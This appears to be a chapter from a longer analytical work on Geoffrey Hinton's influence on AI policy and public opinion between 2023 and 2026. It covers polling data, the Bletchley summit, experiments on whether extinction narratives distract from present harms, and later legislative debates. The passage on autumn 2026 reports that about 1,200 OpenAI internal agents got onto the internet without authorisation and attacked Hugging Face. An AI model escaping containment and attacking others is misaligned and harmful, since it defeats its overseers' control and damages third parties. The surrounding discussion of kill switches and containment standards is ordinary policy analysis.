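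### Politicians in 2023

The statement reached heads of government quickly. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how public figures discuss risk, mentions the White House and 10 Downing Street among the surprising places where existential risk from AI had come up.

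These discussions preceded the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that few governments would have signed a year earlier. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Hinton contributed to this in person as well as through the statement. He told the BBC in 2024 that people in Downing Street had consulted him, though he recalled advising them that a universal basic income would be a good idea because AI would take so many jobs. In October 2023, about a week before the summit, he, Bengio and their co-authors published the open letter that asked governments to protect whistleblowers.

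Bengio did more than Hinton of the work that governments asked for. He testified to the US Senate in July 2023 and later led the international scientific report on AI safety commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Hinton mostly gave interviews. In May he had told CNN that he was "just a scientist" who had suddenly realised that AI systems were getting smarter than people, and he didn't claim to know how to regulate them.

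President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought senators and technology executives together in 2023 to plan AI legislation. Congress has passed no guardrails on AI development since, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

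Hinton's influence on policy is easier to judge in California, where he backed a particular bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it in 2024, and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, nine days before the Nobel committee announced Hinton's prize.

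### Public opinion

YouGov's polls are the best for comparing the public's mood before and after the resignation because YouGov has repeated its questions. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The poll had also asked about the pause letter, which might have alarmed people, so YouGov asked again later that month with changes to the survey and got almost the same result. Americans worried more about at least four other possible causes of extinction.

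| When | Who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Britons | Is AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction? (up to three choices) | 5% chose it |
| February 2022 | Britons | The same | 7% |
| About May 2023 | Britons | The same | 17% |
| 3 April 2023 | Americans | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| 20 November 2023 | Americans | The same | 43% |
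| March 2025 | Americans | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | Americans | The same | 43% |

American concern about AI did not rise after Hinton left Google. It was three points lower in YouGov's November survey of 1,989 people, but that fall may mean little, since YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for a survey of about that size. YouGov recorded a drop and then a recovery in 2025, two years too late to have much to do with his departure.

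The British figures look quite different, because YouGov has a measurement from before ChatGPT. The share who named AI more than doubled in 15 months, while no other cause of extinction gained. But those 15 months included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the pause letter as well as Hinton's departure, and the American results suggest that much of the worry already existed by early April. AI also remained well behind nuclear war, which 55% of Britons chose. Britons had changed their minds about what might cause an extinction, but they were no more likely than before to expect one.

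Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 about how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. It repeated the survey in June, after both the resignation and the extinction statement. Worry rose only slightly, despite intense public debate about AI in those two months. The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%, and the share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%.

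### What would have happened without him

The order of events in 2023 rules out some of the influence that people credit to Hinton:

| Date | Event | Could his resignation have contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Pause letter | No |
| 3 April | 46% of Americans say they are concerned about extinction | No; even his CBS interview was only nine days old |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI | No |
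| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of four AI companies | Hardly; the news was three days old |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Yes |
| 7 June | Britain announces its AI safety summit | Yes, mainly through the statement |
| November | Bletchley declaration | Yes, along with many other people |

If Hinton had retired quietly, the public would still have had ChatGPT, and Bengio would still have been warning legislators. The statement would probably have appeared with Bengio's name at the top and made nearly as much news, since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it too. The British government had committed money before it could have heard of the resignation, and its taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute.

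Without Hinton's departure, the burst of coverage in the first week of May would not have happened. GPT-4 had impressed people without making it clear how they should feel about it, and the pause letter was a petition backed by Elon Musk, whom many readers distrusted. Hinton gave reporters a story about one elderly scientist who had helped to invent the technology and now feared it. That story probably brought the subject to people who would never have read a petition, though the polls can't show that it made them more worried.

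Hinton's departure also changed the argument among people who were already paying attention. Critics had been able to dismiss fear of AI takeover as a concern of philosophers and science-fiction fans who had never built a neural network. After May 2023 they had to explain why Hinton was wrong, and several stopped calling the fear ignorant and began calling it a distraction.

### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

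Nature ran an editorial in June 2023 headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, critics of the May statement listed biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes among those present risks. Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about rogue machines from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that the real harms deserved the attention being given to talk of the end of humanity.

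None of this shows whether the danger is real, because a warning can be distracting and still be true. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered the complaint about distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. *Big bang, low bar* makes a related criticism of Nature's editors. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so critics who want to drop the subject need to argue that the probability is extremely low.

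They can, but whether they do is an empirical question, and researchers have tested part of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February.
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May.
- 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi split each sample at random into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing quality similar across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years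 and how big their impact would be.

If existential risk distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. Mostly they didn't:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, weak evidence |
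| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, weak evidence | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran, because running many tests produces some striking results by luck. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger sample in June did not reproduce the result. In February, reading about extinction even made people somewhat more worried about immediate harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes the whole technology look worse.

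In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments also help explain why the polls stayed flat. Reading five alarming headlines in a row moved people's rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even immediately afterward.

The experiments tested readers, though, and the critics were also worried about institutions. Ministers have limited time and research funders have limited money, even if voters can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws this distinction by contrasting Hoes and Gilardi's result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Bletchley is a fair example of the critics' concern, since its organisers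 concentrated on the most advanced models and gave less time to bias in the systems that police forces and employers already used. The evidence on the news media favours Hinton's side, because existential risk ranked below most other kinds of harm in the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied.

### After the Nobel Prize

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work, mostly from the 1980s, that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize recognized that work rather than his forecasts, and receiving it didn't give him any new knowledge about when machines would overtake people. He used the occasion to repeat his warning. He also said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, referring to Sutskever's part in Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023.

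The Nobel Prize mostly changed how people introduce Hinton. "Nobel laureate" needs no explanation, unlike "Godfather of AI", and newspapers from Denmark to Pakistan now mention the prize in the headline or the first lines. It may well have helped get him invited to speak to governments, but he had been famous enough for that since 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 governments had more pressing reasons to listen.

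Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders wanted senators to discuss with leading experts an incident that began that July. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents had got onto the internet without authorisation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sanders scheduled an hour-long briefing for 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach. Nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak.

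That evening Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch for rogue systems. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Kennedy told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to legislate before the November elections was essentially gone.

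Hinton gave that bill little support. He told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). An AI-generated summary at the top of a Greek report, Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, wrongly credited Hinton with proposing the kill-switch law himself.

A week after the briefing, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Hinton had signed a public call for a prohibition in October 2025, but that one would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it. The timing is weak evidence that Hinton influenced the bill, because Sanders had invited him and can't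 have needed much persuading. The invitation is better evidence that Hinton was useful as a witness than that he could change votes.

A programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge then published the paper on an intelligence explosion on 28 September. Its more than 20 authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. The paper was far more specific than the 22-word statement of 2023. According to Stan, the authors cited Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI did with only light human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also wrote that, on a tentative extrapolation, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

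Those figures came from the companies, and a government would find them more useful than Hinton's impressions. Hinton added his name and reputation. OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models, but it did so in the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the pause can't be credited to the paper.

On 13 October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Unlike the 2023 statement, this narrower request named something governments could build, and anyone can check whether they do. Creating the body would require American support, but in a Guardian interview published the same day, which Constantin describes, Hinton insulted President Trump and said that Trump understood almost nothing about AI.

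A month later, on 13 November, Hinton spoke to the EU's leaders in Dublin at their first summit devoted to AI, called by António Costa, president of the European Council. The only other outside speaker was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. The pairing reflected a conflict in the agenda. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described that agenda as "competitiveness first", with Europe trying to catch up with the United States and China. A budget dispute had stalled the EU's plan for seven enormous AI data centres, and the leaders also had to discuss Ukraine after American envoys arrived in Dublin to meet President Zelenskiy.

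Burne reported that the leaders debated regulation and global governance, and Euronews reported that they discussed how to build up Europe's AI industry responsibly. Mensch could offer them a European company to support, while Hinton was asking them to worry about a technology they were trying to get more of. The summit was informal, and such summits normally end without formal conclusions, so the leaders could hear him out without having to decide anything.
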